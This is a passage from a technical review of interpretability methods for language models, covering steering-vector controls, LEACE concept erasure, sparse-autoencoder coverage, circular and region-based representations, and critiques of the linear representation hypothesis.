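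CARE did less well at steering. It had the best score in only 19 of the 30 settings, including three of the nine for toxicity. The difference in means had the best score in the other 11. To steer grammatical number, the researchers replaced an activation's reading along the direction with the reading from a paired opening of the other number, then compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. In GPT-2, the difference in means read number with 6% accuracy on the reversed test but changed the verb more effectively than CARE did. The difference in means presumably still contains the vector for number, and if the paired opening has the same structure, the swap would change little else. In Gemma-2B, CARE steered best, but no method made the wrong verb more likely than the right one on average.

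A direction can also fail in a new context because the model represents the concept differently there. To detect this, Karlekar and colleagues swap the residuals between contexts and measure how much accuracy falls. In tests on artificial data, swapping had almost no effect when only the shared direction determined the label, but it lowered accuracy sharply when the two contexts had conflicting directions. In the conflicting case, logistic regression with a single direction scored only 54%, compared with 92–96% for CARE.

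*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a similar result in real models. It examines function vectors, which summarise a task from the examples in a prompt and can make a model perform it. The vector for a concept computed from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to the one computed from multiple-choice questions. A researcher whose direction fails on a new style of question should therefore compute another direction from that style before blaming a confound.

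### Shuffled labels and random directions

In a shuffled-label test, the researcher reassigns the labels at random, recomputes the direction and repeats the evaluation. Held-out accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, near-copies of some texts are probably in both the training and test sets.

Shuffling the labels also shows which measurements are poor evidence that the model represents the concept, such as the length of the estimated difference in means. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and 50 examples per class, that length was about 16, and shuffled labels would give about 12.8.

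Flexible probes need a stricter control. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the words. Researchers subtract the accuracy on these labels from the accuracy on the real ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* applied a small nonlinear probe with this control to ten function vectors that steered well but could not be read by simpler decoders. The probe read five of them, and no decoder the researchers tried could read the other five.

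Random directions are the equivalent control for steering. A concept direction that is no better than random still has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of 19 random directions, so beating one or two proves little. The random directions should have the same length as the concept direction and be tuned in the same way.

How the researcher draws the random control directions also matters. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses a random direction and the part of it perpendicular to the concept direction, but in thousands of dimensions these are nearly the same vector. A random vector also lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary. The difference between the activations of two random texts, scaled to the right length, is a stricter control because it lies more along directions in which activations vary.

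A flexible enough search can fit almost any explanation to a network. When a method searches for a whole subspace that changes the output, the control should therefore be a random subspace of the same size. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports the effect of its learned subspace only as the margin above this baseline.

### Related concepts

A direction for dogs should give low readings on texts about wolves, not only on texts about tax law. AxBench's hard negatives test this, but there are few of them. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a portion of AxBench with 36 positive examples, 36 random negatives and only two to eight hard negatives for each of ten concepts. A direction that separated the random negatives perfectly and the hard ones no better than chance would still have an AUROC of about 0.94 over all the negatives, so it is better to report results on the hard negatives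 separately.

Steering studies that test one concept at a time also can't show that a concept's direction is independent of other concepts, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out. Low cosine similarity between directions doesn't show independence either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) computed directions for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet all five moved the model's behaviour mainly along one axis, which the paper calls agency. Later layers can turn very different steering vectors into the same change in behaviour, so researchers have to measure related behaviours directly.

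*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) summarises such measurements as the ratio of the effect that deleting a direction has on its target to the effect it has on everything else. A ratio near 1 suggests that the deletion caused general damage.

### Linear erasure

If later layers use a direction for grammatical number, deleting it should harm verb agreement more than deleting a random direction does. But the deletion has to be complete, and removing one projection may not be enough. In the earlier worked example, the class averages were (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the best linear classifier had the direction (1, 0.25). Removing the projection onto that direction leaves the averages 0.73 apart, so a new probe could still classify 57% of the activations correctly.

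Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear erasure is complete, meaning no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average activation. When these averages are equal, a linear score also has the same average in every class, because its average over a class equals the score of the class's average activation. The usual loss functions are convex, so a score that varies around that shared average can't do better than one fixed at it.

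LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. It works in three steps:

1. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that the variance is 1 in every direction.
2. Remove the projection onto the directions that separate the classes.
3. Reverse the whitening.

For a concept with two classes, the result is

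h′ = h − [w·(h − m) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where m is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the linear discriminant but subtracts a multiple of the difference in means. In the example, both (0, 0) and (1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5). The average squared change is 2.1, compared with 3.0 for setting every projection onto the difference in means to its overall average, which also makes the class averages equal.

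An erasure method that removes too much can lead to wrong conclusions. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. When Belrose and colleagues used it to erase parts of speech from the language model BERT, it removed 360 dimensions, but probes could still partly recover the concept. The damage to BERT's predictions was greatest at layer 6. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, and the damage was greatest at layer 11, although parts of speech are easiest to read in earlier layers.

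To erase a concept from a whole model, the researchers fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the altered activations on, and repeat this at each later layer. Erasing parts of speech raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on grammatical information in linear form, but how much it does so is less certain. The loss of Pythia 12B rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with token frequencies alone, so some of the increase is probably general damage. Random subspaces are also a weak control, because 17 random directions out of 4,096 contain only about 0.4% of the variance on average.

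### When the concept survives removal

After LEACE, a linear probe trained on the same activations used to fit the eraser must perform at chance, so this test only checks that the code is correct. If a linear probe succeeds on new texts, the class averages still differ on those texts, perhaps because the eraser was fitted on too few examples or on examples very different from the new texts.

If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the classes' activations have the same average but are distributed differently, like those of the strongly opinionated and lukewarm reviews in the earlier example. Later layers are nonlinear and could use this difference. So if erasing a concept linearly doesn't change the output, the model may still be using the concept in another form.

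He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe another way for a concept to survive, which arises when it is correlated with a second one. Take the sentence openings from the CARE training set, and suppose the first entry of the activation is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, while the second is 1 for a relative clause and −1 for none. LEACE sets the first entry to 0 and subtracts 0.9 times its old value from the second. The second entry then has these values:

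| | Plural | Singular |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Simple | −1.9 | −0.1 |

Both classes average 0 because 95% of plurals have a clause and 95% of singulars don't, so a linear probe can't distinguish them. But anyone who knows the sentence type can read the grammatical number perfectly.

He and colleagues found this kind of leakage after LEACE in all four vision models they tested, using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. They also proved that when two binary concepts are correlated, a method that keeps one linearly readable cannot hide the other from linear probes both overall and within each class of the first. The proof also applies to activations in language models, so researchers should run the recovery test separately within each class of a correlated concept.

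### Whether the output changes for the right reason

Steering can produce the expected output without acting on the model's representation of the concept. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* studied three language models that had to judge whether arithmetic statements were true. A search found a small subspace in which steering could turn incorrect answers into correct ones, but this subspace encoded the answer the model was about to give rather than whether the statement was true. On new statements, a probe on the subspace identified the model's own answer perfectly and the true answer only at chance. The two labels differ only when the model is wrong, so a test set on which the model is nearly always right could not have revealed the problem.

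A steering vector can also favour one answer without improving the model's reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests for this by applying vectors that supposedly repair a model's reasoning while the model works on rules it already handles well. A real repair should not change those answers, but a general bias towards "false" would make many of them wrong. The paper found that the vectors often imposed such a bias.

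A direction can also seem to have no effect because it was tested with the wrong sign. In one model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, the closest match to a known concept pointed the opposite way, with a weight of −0.82. The code pushed along it as if the match were positive and measured an effect of exactly zero. Researchers should test both signs of a direction before concluding that it has no effect.

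### Do steering vectors match SAE latents?

If a steering vector represents a concept and a sparse autoencoder has a latent for the same concept, the two should be related. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) tested this on 950 concepts from AxBench and a set on computer security, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. For each vector, Shukla checked whether the concept's own latent was among the 20 that matched the vector best.

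Vectors matched the latents for their concepts in at most 0.4% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer. Guessing would succeed about 0.12% of the time in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Vectors computed by formula resembled some latents, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour the most, yet were nearly perpendicular to the latents for their concepts. Shukla concludes that a vector's effect on behaviour doesn't show that it represents the concept.

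But the problem could instead be in the latents or their descriptions. Wu and colleagues took AxBench's concepts from descriptions of latents, so if a description is wrong, even a perfect direction for the concept should not match the latent.

*Steering LLMs?* gives evidence that this is a real problem. It relabelled latents in Gemma-2-9B by matching their activations to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches for each forum and layer. Steering with these latents produced the labelled topic nearly as reliably as prompting, while latents with their original descriptions did much worse. However, the method also selects latents that steer better than average even under their old descriptions, so better labels account for only part of the gain.

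Decomposing a steering vector with an SAE can also give misleading results. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* passed a steering vector through an SAE's encoder and found that the most active latent had a value of 95.0. A vector of zeros produced the same two most active latents, with a value of 89.1 for the first. Steering vectors have much smaller norms than activations, so the encoder's fixed biases determined most of the result. Comparing directions by cosine similarity avoids this problem, and the nearly perpendicular trained vectors suggest that the problem doesn't fully explain Shukla's result.

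Finally, a concept may be spread over many latents. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model*, 48 latents were needed to account for half of the autonomy vector's squared length, and 113 for half of the tool-use vector's. A search for one named latent in the top 20 could easily miss a concept that an SAE has split this way.

Shukla's result is therefore strong evidence that common steering vectors and named latents usually disagree, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong. An SAE's good scores can't show this either, because SAEs trained on random networks can also score well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak link between how interpretable they were and how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order. A fairer recovery test would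 use concepts from an independent source and include artificial vectors that contain a known latent, to confirm that the procedure can find it.

### Perturbation along concept and random directions

Another test needs neither concept labels for the output nor an SAE. If a model uses superposition, its later layers should ignore most of the resulting interference. A small push in a random direction looks like interference and should fade, while a push of the same size along a direction the model uses should have a larger effect. The test has four steps:

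1. Choose an early layer and rotate the last token's activation towards a concept direction, keeping its length constant.
2. Measure how far this moves the activation at the second-to-last layer.
3. Repeat the measurement at increasing angles.
4. Compare the resulting curve with curves for random directions.

Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B tested three concept directions: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. The researchers computed each difference in means from 30 matched prompts per class and applied it to ten new prompts. As expected, the later layers responded to the concept directions at much smaller angles than to random ones, even though the random directions were differences between real texts. The result held for other measures of the response and when the activation's length could change. In Qwen, turning the activation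 about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made roughly 80% of the output tokens Mandarin, and the internal response peaked at about the same angle.

Most SAE directions behaved like random ones, even those of latents that were active on the prompt. This is evidence that the model doesn't compute with those directions, though SAEs at later layers might do better.

The test shows that the model is sensitive to a direction, but not which concept the direction stands for. The confounded direction for number would probably pass, since models surely use information about relative clauses. Two of the three concepts involved switching the language of the whole text, and a narrower concept might produce a much smaller response. The test is most useful for rejecting directions that don't affect the model.

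### A checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| High training accuracy, near-chance held-out accuracy | Overfitting | More examples, a stronger penalty or the difference in means |
| Accuracy falls below 50% when a link is reversed | A spurious correlation in the training texts | Match the examples, or average the directions from each context |
| The direction fails on a new style, but one computed from that style works | The model represents the concept differently there | One direction per context, or a shared direction with residuals |
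| Shuffled labels still give good accuracy | Near-copies in both the training and test sets | Split the data by source or question |
| Random directions steer just as well | The push is too large, or the trained strength does the work | Lower the strength and tune both kinds of direction equally |
| High readings on related concepts | The negative examples were too easy | Add near misses and recompute |
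| A linear probe recovers the concept after removal | Removal of only one direction, or different texts | Refit LEACE on a broader set |
| Only a nonlinear probe recovers the concept | The classes differ in shape, not in average | Use a nonlinear test, and don't infer that the model ignores the concept |
| The concept is recoverable only within groups | A correlation with another concept | Erase and test within each group |
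| The direction reads well, but steering does nothing | Wrong sign or layer, or later layers don't use it | Push both ways and at several layers |
| Steering works, but the reading follows the model's answer and not the truth | The direction represents the model's decision | Test on cases that the model gets wrong |
| The vector matches no named latent | A wrong description, a split concept or a poor vector | Relabel the latents and test the procedure on known vectors |

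## Concepts that a set of directions misses

The directions in a set can all pass these tests even if the set misses much of what the model uses. A set's coverage is the share of the concepts a model uses, or of its activations, that the set accounts for. Coverage can fall short in three ways, and each needs its own measurement.

| Gap | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed or named the concept | A list of single words has no entry for politely declining an invitation | Check the inventory against an independent list of concepts, and the names against the texts |
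| The dictionary did not learn the concept | The model knows a London borough that no latent represents | Search the latents for things the model knows, and study the reconstruction error |
| The concept is not a single direction | The days of the week form a circle | Test several directions together, at several strengths |

### Concepts without a name

A set of directions built from a list of named concepts covers only the concepts someone thought to list. PaCE's list has 40,000 common words. J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens and account for a small share of an activation's variance. A set can fit an activation well even when it lacks a direction for the right concept, as when "cat" and "formal" were used in place of "happy". To check for missing concepts, researchers therefore need concepts from an independent source, such as facts the model can state when asked, and can count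 how many of them have a direction in the set.

SAEs learn directions without a list of concepts, but their latents still need descriptions. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) tested the published descriptions for public SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They decomposed 50 activations into latents and had a language model judge whether each active latent's description was related to the text. Latents with related descriptions made up only 29% of the total, weighted by the length of the vector each latent contributed. The other latents might still represent real concepts but have the wrong descriptions, so the 29% depends on the quality of the descriptions as well as the directions.

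### Concepts the dictionary did not learn

A dictionary can fail to learn concepts that the model knows, as Templeton and colleagues found in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents at the last token. The model described each latent based on texts that activated it, and a person judged whether the description specifically mentioned the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

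The researchers then searched for 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, which left around 12 million live ones, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. For activations with 4,096 entries, that dictionary would have about 8 trillion weights.

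A reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. As Templeton and colleagues point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Their search also covered only five latents at one token, so it may have missed a few latents. And because they trained the SAEs on data much like the model's own, they couldn't tell whether a concept has to be common in the SAE's training data or in the model's to get a latent.

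Besides frequency, overlap between concepts probably affects which ones an SAE misses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a formula for what an SAE learns under simplified assumptions. In that solution, concepts that interfere with many others are too weak or missing.

Researchers know every true direction in artificial activations, so they can measure coverage exactly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs learned directions with true ones and measures how well they align. It also counts the different concepts that the latents match best and divides by the number of latents. If three of four latents match "dog" best and the fourth matches "cat", this second score is 2/4, or 0.5.

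### Why explained variance is not coverage

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, but this figure doesn't measure the share of concepts they contain. A concept's share of the variance depends on how often it occurs and how long its vector is. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries with a variance of 1 each, and a concept adds a vector of length 10 at one token in 10,000. The concept contributes about 100/10,000 = 0.01 to a total variance of 4,096. An SAE could miss a thousand such concepts and leave only about 0.24% of the variance unexplained. This is how the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data could explain most of the variance while missing most of the directions.

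A single direction can also dominate the score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models and found that the first principal component held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The cause is a few entries that take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first in the text, and draw attention to those tokens. If w is the component's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

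unexplained share of everything = (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

With w = 0.99, an SAE that explains only half of the remaining 1% of the variance still has a total explained variance of 99.5%. The researchers' SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a total explained variance of 99.96% but left 33% of the variance outside w unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share was 12–33%.

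Those SAEs, trained on Wikipedia text, were small, with four times as many latents as the activation has entries. The public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have a milder form of the problem. Their error outside the first component is about 2.1 times the reported error. Leaving out the first token of each text cut the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

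The dominant component also distorts which latents look important. Suppose it lies along (1, 0). One latent with that direction could rebuild it, but so could a pair with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), whose second entries cancel. There are infinitely many such combinations, and nothing in a TopK SAE's training favors one, so each run finds a different one. Deleting one latent of the pair leaves a large error in the second entry, which damages the model and makes the latent seem important. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43–48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with 19–27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

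To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. The share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The error in the rest of the activation fell by a third in the Qwen model but by less than 5% in the others. Researchers who report explained variance should probably calculate it without the first component, though even then it is a weak indicator of how well the SAE captures rare concepts.

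### Dark matter

The next question is what the unexplained part contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed the astronomers' term for it. They studied public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they computed the error vector e = h − ĥ and fitted the matrix B that best predicts e from the activation:

e = Bh + remainder.

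If an SAE's only fault is that it lacks some directions, Bh should capture most of the error. For example, if an activation is (x₁, x₂, x₃) and the SAE reconstructs only the first two entries, the error is (0, 0, x₃), which is a linear function of the activation. If Bh leaves much of the error unexplained, that would suggest another cause, such as a concept without a fixed direction or a mistake by the encoder.

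The linear part typically explained about half of the variance of the error vector, with a range of 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's squared length even better, explaining 70–95% of its variance. Large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so extra latents don't help equally on every token.

In the middle layers, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. If that trend continues, no SAE of this kind will explain the activations completely, however large it is. Using a better encoder, which chose the latents by gradient pursuit, reduced the total error by only 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

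Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 points less interpretable. Both gaps fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned concepts, but they are small. The nonlinear part harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it is not just noise with no effect on the model.

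*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) starts from the more optimistic hypothesis that much of the error consists of linear concepts the SAE hasn't learned, and trains SAEs on text from a single domain. This might well reduce the linear part of the error. The 12–33% that Delisle and Tan found in 2026 is a total that doesn't separate the linear part from the rest.

### Weekdays in a circle

The days of the week are the standard example of a concept that needs more than one direction. Suppose a model places them evenly around a circle, with these coordinates:

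| Day | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62 along the first direction. Turning the direction by 10 degrees gives each day a different reading, but the days are then ordered Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. No single direction keeps every day next to its neighbours. With two directions, "one day later" is the same operation for every day, a turn of about 51 degrees. If the model instead put the days on a line from 1 to 7, "one day later" would mean adding 1 for every day except Sunday, where it would mean subtracting 6.

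*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* gives a definition that separates such cases from collections of directions. A representation with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might be. The circle can't be split in either way. If the first entry is 1, the second must be 0, and rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence.

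The researchers searched for irreducible representations by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilding activations from one group at a time, and scoring each resulting cloud of points by how far it was from splitting in either way. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers found few other groups they could interpret, and they didn't know whether this was because such concepts are rare or because the search was weak.

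They then tested whether models compute with the circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the weekday's token, they changed the position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 correctly, so finding a circle does not show that the model can calculate with it.

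### A ring or seven spokes

A circle suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something too. The original study found some support for this, as "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

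They fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 2 and steered the model around it in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. When they steered at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier seen smooth changes.

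Gupta and colleagues then looked for something the gaps between days could represent. Clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved activations about as far as clock times did. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, but a push of the same length in a direction off the ring changed it by 1–2 hours.

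Sentences that were uncertain about the day didn't fill the gaps between days on the circle either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. Ordinary text also left gaps. The researchers took tens of thousands of web excerpts that ended in a day of the week and swapped in each of the other six days. After they subtracted what the seven versions of each excerpt had in common, the activations fell into seven clusters.

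This result fits the linear representation hypothesis better than the original circle did. It matches Olah's suggestion that each day could be a ray in a plane, with distance from the centre representing confidence. But weekdays take seven discrete values, so they are perhaps the concept most likely to look this way. Continuous concepts such as colour or temperature might behave differently. Some of the staircase pattern also came from the scores of the weekday tokens themselves, although a weaker version remained without them.

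### How a dictionary hides a curve

An SAE can preserve a circular concept but not show how its parts are related. It could learn one latent for each day of the week and rebuild every activation accurately without showing that the seven latents belong together or that Sunday comes before Monday. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* for manifolds, by which they mean curved shapes with few dimensions. They found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for age, temperature and colour as well as for days.

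An SAE can represent a curve in two distinct ways. A small group of latents can span the space that contains the curve. The same latents are then active at every point, and only their strengths change. Alternatively, each latent can cover one stretch of the curve; for temperature, one latent might represent "about 20 degrees". In experiments, real SAEs mixed the two, with many redundant latents of varying selectivity. In tests on artificial curves, a compact group emerged only when the number of active latents was about right. With too few or too many, the representation fragmented.

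This could explain several earlier difficulties. Many sets of latents can cover the same curve, so two training runs may find different sets that work equally well. Steering with one latent pushes the activation in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. The texts that activate one latent may be hard to interpret without the texts that activate its neighbours.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the curves by looking for latents that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely. For instance, latents for Monday and Friday should almost never be active at the same token. Comparing the latents' directions did not always reveal such groups. Searching by joint activity found both known and new curves, but the researchers acknowledge that it is unreliable because some latents respond to several things.

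For directions computed from labelled examples, low agreement between the paired differences can be a sign that the examples came from different parts of a curve. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that directions with low agreement also steer less well.

### Regions instead of directions

Shafran and colleagues replaced the dictionary with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides activation space into thousands of regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ, whose columns are the main directions in which activations vary within that region. An activation in region k is

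h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where z holds the amounts of the local directions. Suppose a region for film genres has its centre at (10, 0) and one local direction, (0, 1), that runs from comedy to horror. The activation (10, 3) is then the centre plus 3 units towards horror. In a region for verbs, the same direction could separate past from present. Local directions therefore suit concepts whose encoding varies with context, and several neighbouring regions can cover a curve in nearly flat pieces.

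The researchers trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region, using 100 million activations for each MFA. Training starts from the centres of ordinary clusters, then adjusts the centres and local directions together to make the activations as probable as possible. The trained MFA assigns a new activation a probability for each region, and one region usually gets most of the probability. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered a broad theme such as films. For 61% of the regions tested, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme.

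One test measured how well each method isolates a fact about a city or the pointer to an answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers used labels to select parts of the MFA or the SAE, swapped those parts between prompts and checked whether the right aspect of the answer changed. The last column shows results for the best supervised method, which learns its own directions from the labels.

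| Model and task | Principal components | SAE | MFA | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, answer pointer | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
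| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answer pointer | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks. Using only the centres barely changed the results for facts in Gemma-2-2B, but it cut accuracy on the answer pointer from 80% to 39%. The model apparently represents a city's continent by the region an activation falls in, and the position of an answer by variation within a region.

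To steer with an MFA, the researchers moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ.

Moving activations towards an MFA centre gave about twice the median score of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and about a third more in Llama-3.1-8B, although the MFA did less well at layer 8 of the Llama model. Prompting and ReFT-r1 did better than the MFA. The test used a single opening, "I think that", and scored only whether the concept was present and the text was fluent. Moving towards a centre also shrinks everything else in the activation, so the method might have scored lower on a test that required the model to follow an instruction.

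The MFA scored 96% on the measure where SAEs scored 29%. This comparison overstates the MFA's advantage, because its decompositions have only two main parts, the centre and the local offset, which are easier to interpret than dozens. People also judged the offset by whether nearby activations shared a concept, while the SAE's latents had to match a published description.

Despite the gain in simplicity, an MFA describes combinations of independent concepts less efficiently than a dictionary does. If ten concepts can each be present or absent independently, a dictionary needs ten directions to describe all 1,024 combinations. An MFA must either give the combinations their own regions or repeat the ten directions inside every region where they vary. It therefore seems better suited to finding what kind of thing an activation represents than to listing all the concepts in it.

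### One vector, four tasks

Even if a model represents some concepts as circles or regions, a direction could still mean the same thing wherever it applies. Hewitt challenges that assumption in a November 2026 note with two experiments, one for each part of Olah's definition.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steered a language model towards a different task and no other. One of the tasks was to write responses with negative sentiment. If scaling a direction changed only the intensity of its concept, a larger α should have produced more of the same concept. In the other experiment, Hewitt found vectors v₁ and v₂ that each steered well towards a task of their own, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors combined their concepts, v₁ + v₂ should have combined the first two tasks.

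It is easy to see how a nonlinear network could do this. Let x be the reading along v, and suppose that a later layer computes

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3).

A group of neurons can produce an output that is 1 when the reading x is 2 and 0 whenever x is below 1 or above 3. Another group could respond only around x = 6 and have a different effect. When two vectors are added, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from their readings outputs 0 if one reading is 1 and the other is 0, but outputs 1 if both are 1. Nobody has to design such neurons, because gradient descent has thousands of entries to adjust and may find a line along which several different values are useful.

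A reader could object that these vectors are unnatural because Hewitt trained them to produce a surprising result, whereas a difference in means or an SAE latent comes from activations that the model computed itself. Hewitt replies that there is no clear sense in which the other vectors are more natural, since averages in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and trained vectors steer better with fewer side effects. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

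The reply is only partly convincing. The success of random directions in CLAS showed that steering well is different from being what the model uses to represent a concept. One could, for example, call a push natural if the resulting activation resembles those that ordinary text produces. A difference in means from well-matched examples meets that standard at about its original length, but a single direction applied at four very different strengths would probably fail it at some of them. Steering often uses strengths well outside the natural range, though, and the objection is no defense there.

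The experiments also show what later layers do with an altered activation, not how the model encodes sentiment when it reads a review. The activation's component along a sentiment direction could still grow steadily with the sentiment of real texts. But the experiments do show that a vector that steers towards a task isn't necessarily that task's direction at every strength and in every combination.

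As Hewitt says, the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis survives because some directions may behave linearly. Hewitt also grants that linear probes and additive steering work well, but objects to treating linearity as a fact that safety work can rely on. Testing a steering vector at one strength therefore supports using it only at about that strength. Using it at twice the strength, or together with another vector, requires a new test.
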